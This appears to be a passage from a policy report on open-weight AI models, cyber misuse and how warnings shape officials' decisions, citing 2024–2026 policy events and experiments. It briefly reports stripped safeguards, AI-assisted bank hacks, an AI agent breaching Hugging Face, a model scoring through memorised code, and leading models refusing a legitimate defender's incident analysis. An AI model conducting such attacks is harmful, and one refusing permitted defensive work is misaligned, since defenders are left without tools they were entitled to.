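A campaigner could truthfully tell a minister that the model doubles the risk of a catastrophe, while a lobbyist for the developer could truthfully say that it raises an attacker's chance of success by one hundredth of a percentage point. The minister needs the extra expected loss, $1 billion a year, to weigh against the model's benefits and the cost of restricting it, and neither statement gives her that figure. The figure also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model doubles the number of attempts too, as Gopal and colleagues' reply implies it might, the extra loss is $3 billion a year. A laboratory trial can estimate the success rate but provides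 no information about the number of attempts.

### Three options in 2024

American officials adopted marginal risk as their standard in July 2024. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the study that President Biden had ordered, they used it to avoid imposing stricter rules on open models than on other technologies with similar risks. They had received 332 public comments and considered three options:

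- restrict the publication of weights for some models
- keep evaluating open models, and build up the ability to respond
- accept or promote openness.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) chose to keep evaluating whether to restrict open-weight models, because the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It proposed collecting evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, then comparing that evidence with thresholds set in advance. One of its indicators was the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. If that gap is long, officials have time to prepare before open models gain the ability.

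This plan runs into the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released models with the dangerous ability. But if officials restrict models based on a forecast, researchers and small companies immediately lose useful models. NTIA's choice was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024, provided somebody did the monitoring and had the power to act on what they found.

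### From a danger to a contest

The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the debate in early 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that rivalled American ones. *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) records a House hearing that April at which the chairman, Jay Obernolte, warned that America could lose its leadership of the world's AI infrastructure if China overtook it in open-weight models. He wanted to encourage people to adopt American models instead, a framing that called for Americans to publish more of them. In 2023, by contrast, the proposed remedy for open release had been to make publishers liable.

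He also warned that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party a "backdoor" to personal data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company. It does not apply to a business that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, because the business can keep its data there. The app and the weights are easy to confuse because they have the same name.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan made the new framing official. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) quotes the plan's prediction that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". Marginal risk is of little use to an official who shares the plan's concern about whose models the rest of the world will build on, because it measures how much a model adds to deliberate harm.

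### GLM-5.2 and the return of misuse

Cyberattacks became the main misuse concern in June 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI finished testing it three weeks later and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February.

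UK AISI published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models, which NTIA had wanted to track. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in websites. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treated the simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them and they had no active defenders. It called open release "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also listed benefits, such as privacy and lower cost.

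Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Rogin and Frankel report that it scored 57 on a general index of ability, within three points of the best closed American model and ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 51. CAISI found that Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 at building working attacks from known flaws.

These tests measure ability, which attackers may not use well. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a threat analyst explained that criminals no longer had to buy jailbreaks or stolen logins, because they could download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. Another expert said that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in use was still poor. Both can be right, because the attacks found so far may not reflect what criminals can now do.

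Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws, and that in the company's own tests it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws, code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so scores on well-known software may exaggerate the model's skill.

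### The decision to exempt open models

Just before GLM-5.3 appeared, the White House decided not to test Chinese open-weight models under its new safety framework. Officials told American AI companies about the exemption at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework came from an executive order in June and invited companies to submit their most advanced models for government review.

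The exemption is less strange than it looks, because the programme was voluntary and Washington could not have used it to make a Chinese company submit a model. Government testers could also still download a model once it was public, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. But the government gave up the chance to ask to test open models before publication, which is the only time when testing them can prevent harm.

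The administration was divided. Rogin and Frankel report that Bessent and Kratsios favoured a harder line on Chinese developers, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping their models available. In The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued against compulsory rules in general, saying they would choke innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. He also praised American open-source AI.

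The next official warning was about distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models. The agencies asked American companies to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. These measures don't affect weights that are already public, but two months later the advisory became part of the case against Chinese open-weight models.

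### Huawei, DJI and the Korean banks

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the fullest American case against Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months studying why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used these models. The companies chose them for their price, their performance and the freedom to adapt them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) repeats the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that 60% of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could greatly understate use, because nobody counts what companies run on their own machines. It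 could also overstate the Chinese share, since developers who use such a service are probably more willing than most to try different models.

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, open their foreword with two comparisons. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI, also Chinese, then sold cheap drones to police forces, farmers and power companies for years before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The chairmen conclude that the response to early warnings came "far too late".

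The comparisons explain well how such products spread. A buyer keeps all the money they save but bears only a small part of any risk to the country, so warnings alone won't change many purchases.

The two comparisons are weaker evidence of the danger itself. A telephone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, which gives the supplier continuing influence, whereas a company can run a downloaded model without ever contacting its developer. The model could still contain hidden flaws, and the chairmen argue that models are harder to deal with than hardware because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products. But the $5 billion was the cost of removing the equipment, not a measure of any harm it did. Both comparisons also come from cases where Washington eventually accepted the warning. They show that waiting makes removal more expensive, but not whether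 Chinese models need removing.

Replacing a model may also be easier than replacing a radio mast. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take months. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But the switch would be easier for Cursor than for most companies, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

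The committees argue that Chinese models may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this argument "a bit handwavy" and points out that it applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treated everything the models produced as untrusted. Like warnings about secret thefts of weights, the committees' warning is hard to disprove, because a clean test result can't rule out hidden flaws. It may still be true, and the committees also have a classified annex that outsiders can't check. A government could reasonably keep untested Chinese models out of its most sensitive systems on suspicion alone, but suspicion is a poor basis for telling a food delivery company which models to use.

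The chairmen call South Korea "an early warning". Attackers broke into several of its largest banks in late September and early October 2026, and the chairmen stress that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, counted seven affected financial firms and more than 67,000 people whose information was exposed.

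*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the tool, called ARTEX, can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Китайский хакер взломал банки Южной Кореи с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian report of findings by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an attacker who relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used GLM and the closed American model Grok, through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money, and did not link the attacks to any known group.

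The attacks are good evidence that AI speeds up hacking. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that human hackers would have needed weeks or months for a campaign on that scale. The attacks are weaker evidence about open weights, because an attacker who also used a closed American model might have managed with closed models alone, perhaps more slowly or at greater cost. Experts also told the newspaper that the attackers had targeted supporting networks, which were less secure than the banks' core systems. Cheaper tools might have worked on those networks too.

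The example also doesn't match the main restrictions the committees want. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such bans might protect an agency from running a flawed model, but they would not have stopped the Korean attacker, who did not need the banks to run DeepSeek. The chairmen connect Americans' dependence on Chinese models with criminals' use of them through the models' country of origin, but a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other.

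### Restrict, review, compete or open up

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a model's weights can't be recalled once they are published, while a delayed release can still go ahead later. The committees report that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite an American developer's finding that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

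The committees take this as proof that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind, but five months is within AISI's range of four to seven, so the gap had hardly changed since July. However, a model five months behind could now do more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they lag. On that view, a steady gap is not reassuring if the models on both sides of it are becoming dangerous.

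Restrictions on open-weight models are hard to apply to the attackers they are meant to stop. If Congress barred American companies from publishing powerful models, attackers could download Chinese ones, and they would ignore a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Only an agreement that included China would cover the main publishers, and in July President Xi Jinping was calling for more open-source AI. However, the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, so its position may not be fixed.

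Mandatory review of every powerful model, open or closed, is a less drastic proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports it, and Khanna wants a federal agency to test all models for safety, privacy and resistance to cyber breaches. Its appeal is that officials would judge a model by what it can do, without first deciding whether openness or China is the problem. Amodei has a commercial interest, since cheap open models compete with Anthropic's, although Anthropic would face the same review.

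Z.ai's conduct suggests that such a review is practical. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. No American law required it to do so. However, two weeks may be too short to fix the flaws that testers find, and Z.ai itself judged whether the results were good enough. An American agency could require a test before a model is sold or hosted in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading the model from a server abroad.

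Supporters of American open models argue that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap and adaptable, so a ban without a good substitute would cost them money and invite evasion. The committees therefore recommend a national initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in their report. Khanna, who opposes a ban, also wants America to lead in open models. The plan would reduce dependence on China, but it would do nothing by itself about misuse, because an American open-weight model that is good at hacking is as hard to recall as a Chinese one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with Chinese open models is "that they're Chinese", but that is not the main problem for people who worry mostly about cybercrime.

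The best example for the argument that open models help defenders came in July 2026, when an AI agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions.

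This undercuts the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers, which underlies Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of cyber risk. Here a legitimate defender was locked out of the best models, while an attacker could have used GLM-5.2 freely. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that safety rules that restrict defenders while attackers have capable models create "an asymmetric disadvantage". The companies that signed July's open letter against early restrictions made the related argument that when more people examine a model, more of its flaws are found and fixed. The House committees were already worried about the same gap. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee conceded that Chinese models had practical advantages, and its investigators were asking whether American defenders had to choose between restricted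 American models and cheap Chinese ones.

One episode can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, or that companies should publish everything, and Delangue's company depends on people sharing models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued that American companies should control who gets the powerful cyber tools and keep safeguards in place for everyone else. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the breach by adding it to a programme for trusted users. Such a programme helps only if defenders are enrolled before an attack, and a small hospital or a rural bank is less likely than Hugging Face to have applied.

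## Experiments: what gets a response from legislators and officials

Letters, memos and committee reports show how people word their warnings to government, but not whether another wording would have worked better. The officials who respond to a warning may also be the ones who already cared about the subject. A randomised experiment avoids both problems by assigning messages to officials at random, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the message. Researchers have run few such experiments on officials, and the main one on AI policy ran in late 2021, before most of the warnings described above.

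### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. Every version invited legislators to a December webinar.

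| Content | What the email offered |
|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as the faulty arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Organisation's background (the control) | Basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website |

One frame emphasised technological competition, including the rivalry between the United States and China. The other emphasised AI's ethical and social effects. The researchers then recorded who clicked on a link to further material, who registered for the webinar and who attended.

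Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. This surprised them because many people in AI policy call for more technical expertise in government.

Their published summaries give these increases without the underlying rates. A 34% increase would mean about one more office for every hundred emailed if 3% of control offices engaged, but about ten more if 30% did. Some of the increase may also come from the links, since a story or a fact sheet is probably more tempting than a think tank's home page.

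The competition frame, which resembles the later argument that America must not lose to China in open-weight models, had no clear advantage in 2021 over an account of a wrongful arrest. Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. A modest advantage could have gone undetected, however. If about 5% of offices responded to each frame, an experiment of this size would have a margin of error of roughly one percentage point on the difference, which is a fifth of the response rate.

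Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The staffing result is awkward for anyone trying to inform lawmakers, because the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information most.

A click shows only attention, and it may have come from an aide. Schiff and Schiff call narratives "persuasive" in their summary, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or made AI a higher priority. The fieldwork also took place before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a minor subject in most statehouses, and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asks whether the apparent bipartisanship of early AI policy will last. Most importantly for this report, none of the six emails warned about stolen models, misuse or catastrophe. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that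 officials respond only to technical facts, but it can't show whether a frightening story would do better than a sober one.

Another experiment suggests that a legislator's response to an email may reveal little. In 2020, according to the Brennan Center, researchers sent about 35,000 emails on various policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* explains that the researchers expected busy legislators to ignore clearly robotic text. On three of the six issues, the response rates for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other three the machine-written emails got slightly fewer responses. Legislative offices now have more reason to distrust unsolicited email, so these response rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

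Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured an outcome closer to a decision, legislators' positions on bills. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random from 16. He then compared their positions on those bills with their positions on the others. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, these were real bills already on the agenda, which legislators could support if convinced, while someone warning about an AI risk often has no bill to offer.

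### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

The best evidence that information can change what governments do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. From a sample of 1,818 municipalities, the researchers invited the mayors of 881 to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The presenter summarised research finding that such letters work and showed the mayors a template.

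About 38% of the invited mayors came. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so comparing those who came with those who didn't would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who didn't attend. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them.

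Attending the session increased the chance that a municipality sent reminders by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Answers from tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, implied much the same effect. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. The 10-point estimate is for mayors who attended. Across all the invited mayors, most of whom did not attend, the increase was about four points.

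Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked as well, or that the session simply reminded mayors that the letters existed. But the idea was already known to some extent in the control group, where a third of municipalities used the letters, and beliefs about the letters' effect were still more accurate in the treated municipalities more than a year later.

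The result fits Kingdon's account, in which a problem leads to action when a workable solution is available. These mayors wanted more tax revenue, could order the letters themselves and were given a design for them. Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously contentious, and they warn that beliefs may not lead to action as readily when a policy is costly or politically sensitive. Protecting a leading AI model against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and difficult, and restricting open weights faces organised opposition. Asking a ministry to run a security exercise, or to request a list of past incidents from a company, would be more similar to asking a mayor to send reminder letters.

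### Weak studies and strong ones

Much of the argument over AI risk is about how much weight to give a study. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues examined how officials decide this. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores, then offered them the result of a real trial in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36, so they placed some value on research.

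Most officials who saw a result shifted their beliefs towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much smaller than it should have been under a simple statistical model. For example, one American trial was about 38 times the size of another, so under that model it should have had 38 times the weight relative to officials' existing beliefs. Officials gave it only about five times the weight. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their earlier views.

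Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked at the same habit in more detail. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results from new studies, and then assigned probabilities again.

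The benchmark was Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the simple case that Vivalt and Coville used, the weight that a new study deserves is

weight = V(belief) ÷ [V(belief) + V(study)]

where V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Take an official who expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and who then reads that it raised enrolment by 6. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, it deserves a weight of 0.8 and she should revise her estimate to 5.2. If it is vague, with a variance of 16, it deserves a weight of 0.2 and she should move only to 2.8. An official who ignores precision would move about the same distance both times.

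Participants gave some weight to a result's precision, but too little. They also changed their expectations more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would imply, and to be too sure of it, with a range of likely values 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the biases did not differ significantly between the groups, so an expert adviser may not correct them.

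Officials who judge AI evidence this way would distinguish too little between the Boston exercise on pandemic flu, which had 17 participants, and the later randomised laboratory trial, which had 153. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to precision when they saw the number of participants than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. A briefing on biological risk could therefore put the number of people tested next to the result.

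The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI. In the experiment, good news meant that a programme helped children more than expected. A warning that a model can break into networks is bad news, but an official who wants a larger security budget might welcome it. Officials can also accept disappointing results. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used programme revised their views after a large experiment showed that it didn't work.

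### A hundred times as many people

To set priorities, officials have to judge how large a problem is as well as whether it exists. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested how far officials take size into account. The participants were 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, all of whom developed or interpreted evidence or made funding decisions. Each read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one from their department's budget. The descriptions varied at random in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed a final outcome or only an intermediate step.

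When a programme's impact rose by 10%, the value officials placed on it rose by only about 3% (an elasticity of 0.33), rather than the 10% that proportional valuation would imply. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' summary, *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, adds that officials were more sensitive to how long effects lasted (0.58) than to how many people benefited (0.24). If the 0.24 elasticity held over larger changes, a programme that reached 100 times as many people would get only about three times as much money.

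Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. An official might value launching a programme for its own sake, or think that the first thousand beneficiaries matter most. But Toma and Bell raised officials' sensitivity with two aids that added no new facts about a programme's impact, which suggests that officials were partly struggling with the arithmetic. One aid put two similar programmes on the same screen. The other, an "impact calculator", converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected.

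Toma and Bell also gave a similar test to 500 members of the public. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a blog post about the research, reports the separate effects of the aids on that group:

| | Federal officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity with no aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Gain from seeing two programmes together | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gain from the impact calculator | 0.20 | 0.17 |
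| Gain from both aids | Not tested | 0.39 |

The aids worked mainly by lowering what people would pay for programmes with little impact. Participants who had used an aid did no better on later decisions without it, so the aids did not teach a lasting skill.

Participants gave quick answers about invented programmes, with no politics involved, and only 13% of the people contacted took part. Many were recruited through their agencies' own evaluation staff, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most officials are. That bias would make the true sensitivity lower than 0.33, but real budget decisions take longer and involve more people, which could make it higher.

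People who warn about AI usually present one danger at a time. If officials react to scale this weakly, a briefing on a biological attack that might kill a million people would attract only about three times as much money as one on an attack that might kill ten thousand, a hundredth as many. Either briefing might also attract more money than a larger but less dramatic problem that wasn't presented alongside it. Listing theft, cyberattack, biological attack and fraud on one page, with losses in the same unit, would give officials the kind of comparison that helped in the experiment. They would still need the probabilities, which are the most disputed part of the calculation for biological attacks.

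### What moves the public

Experiments on the public are easier to run, and some test warnings about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had little reason to hope the extinction messages would fail.

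Some critics object that extinction warnings may draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review adds that the result doesn't settle whether such warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

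That gap matters because a voter can worry about extinction and biased hiring software on the same day without worrying less about either, while a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction has to drop something else. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore good evidence against a simple claim about how individuals think, but weak evidence about legislatures.

Officials also have different reasons to respond than the public does. A message about children may move a parent to sign a petition, but an official has to consider whether the subject belongs to her department, who would oppose a rule and whether she could defend the cost. A security agency official may find it easier than a parent would to take up the risk of extinction or mass attack, because preparing for unlikely disasters is part of the job.

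Yet in Toma and Bell's experiments, officials and the public were both insensitive to scale, and the same aids helped both groups. Findings about how voters process numbers may therefore apply to officials better than findings about which subjects voters care about.

Voters' concerns can still reach officials indirectly. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A message that works on the average respondent could fail with those partisans. Schiff's earlier finding was that public discussion of AI influenced Congress only when it concerned the economy, which suggests that officials would respond more readily to worries about jobs than to worries about extinction.

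### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how officials respond to warnings about AI security. The closest recent work, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), is a survey. Briefings for lawmakers, such as those by the campaign group ControlAI, have had no randomly chosen comparison group.

Researchers could run such an experiment on state legislators. They could warn some offices about stolen model weights and others about an AI-assisted biological attack, and vary whether the warning stated the odds and whether it came with a draft bill. If they counted sponsored bills as well as clicks, they could test whether officials neglect probability and whether a ready-made proposal matters as much as Kingdon thought.

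Experiments like these would be much harder to run with the people who make the largest decisions about AI. Few officials in any national government handle the security of AI models, so chance could easily put the most receptive ones in the same group. They also talk to one another, so a warning given to half the officials in one ministry would probably reach the other half before anyone could measure the difference. In Brazil, what the mayors learned about reminder letters appears to have reached their tax departments.

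## Surveys and text analyses: what officials and experts put first

Legislators who click on an email about AI may still consider many other problems more important. Researchers can study priorities by asking people to rate a list of risks or by counting the risks that officials mention in their own reports. Two studies from 2026, one of each kind, use the same list of 24 AI risks from a catalogue kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so we can roughly compare experts' priorities with officials'.

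### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in the autumn of 2025. It used the Delphi method, a survey repeated in rounds. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons, then sees the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and may revise. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor's view should carry no more weight than anyone else's. In this study, 214 people completed all three rounds.

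Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable collapse of rights, democracy or privacy. For example, a hypothetical expert who put 5% on negligible, 10% on minor, 35% on substantial, 30% on severe and 20% on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.5.

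The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took any new measures against AI risks and then assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
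| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within this group means little, but misuse is clearly near the top and falls under two categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do mass harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking that could do harm through misuse, accidents or a system pursuing the wrong goals. The categories are so broad that biological weapons and hacking share one, so a minister can't tell from these ratings which threat experts fear more.

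The category nearest to model security, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, is not among the five most severe risks, but neither theft of a model's weights nor open release has its own category. One participant raised theft under weapons and cyberattacks, reasoning that hacking a company costs much less than training a model as good as its best. Saeri and colleagues mention the security of weights as a safeguard that could reduce several risks at once. A list of harms tends to understate theft, because a stolen model does no damage until somebody uses it, and the damage then counts under cyberattacks or weapons.

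In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose this risk. Power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%) followed. The ranking also depended on the question, as overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity.

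### What the experts agreed on, and what a catastrophe meant

The experts agreed most about who is exposed and who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, among other conditions, at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. When the median answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, 81% of ratings met the conditions for consensus, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable". The experts saw users and the public as the most exposed. They held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

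They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially from dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and other risks that, unlike cybercrime, have no track record from which to estimate it.

An official who hears that experts see a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks will probably picture an epidemic or a national blackout, but some of those experts may have been adding up the cost of everyday hacking rather than imagining a single disaster. The threshold of $100 billion in losses over five years comes to $20 billion a year, and one participant wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another comment made the same point about AI scams. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some existing harms exceeded it.

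The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who may not be good forecasters, and they cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records did. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and others volunteered. People who choose to take a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and each rated the subjects they had chosen to work on.

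The survey did not cover which risks would be cheapest or easiest to reduce. Pragmatic measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, which might mean that experts consider the problem fairly tractable. But large risks can also fall by more points because they start higher, and the researchers say their design can't separate the two explanations.

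### A European panel with a different first choice

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study, run in 2024, on the future of AI regulation in the European Union. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part over two rounds, and each round included five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament. The study used a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements rather than settle them. New people joined in the second round, and the organisers did not send participants the full results of the first, so the panel had little chance to converge.

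Asked to choose up to three leading risks to democratic societies, 12 of 22 respondents chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems. But when the same panel ranked priorities for governing AI, evaluating the safety of advanced models came second, behind making AI transparent, fair and trustworthy. A question about democracy is likely to draw answers about elections and corporate power, so the low count for security is weak evidence that these experts considered it unimportant.

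In an item close to the debate over open weights, the panel considered whether governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models, including open-source ones, on safety grounds within a few years. Nearly half thought this desirable, and nearly half thought it unlikely. The gap between what panelists wanted and what they expected was wider for strong global institutions to govern AI, which 86% wanted but only 28% expected by the end of the decade.

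Several panel members praised citizen participation in AI policy in their written comments, but it came last when members ranked it against other measures. Officials who consult such a panel should therefore ask whether its members were describing what they wanted or what they thought possible.

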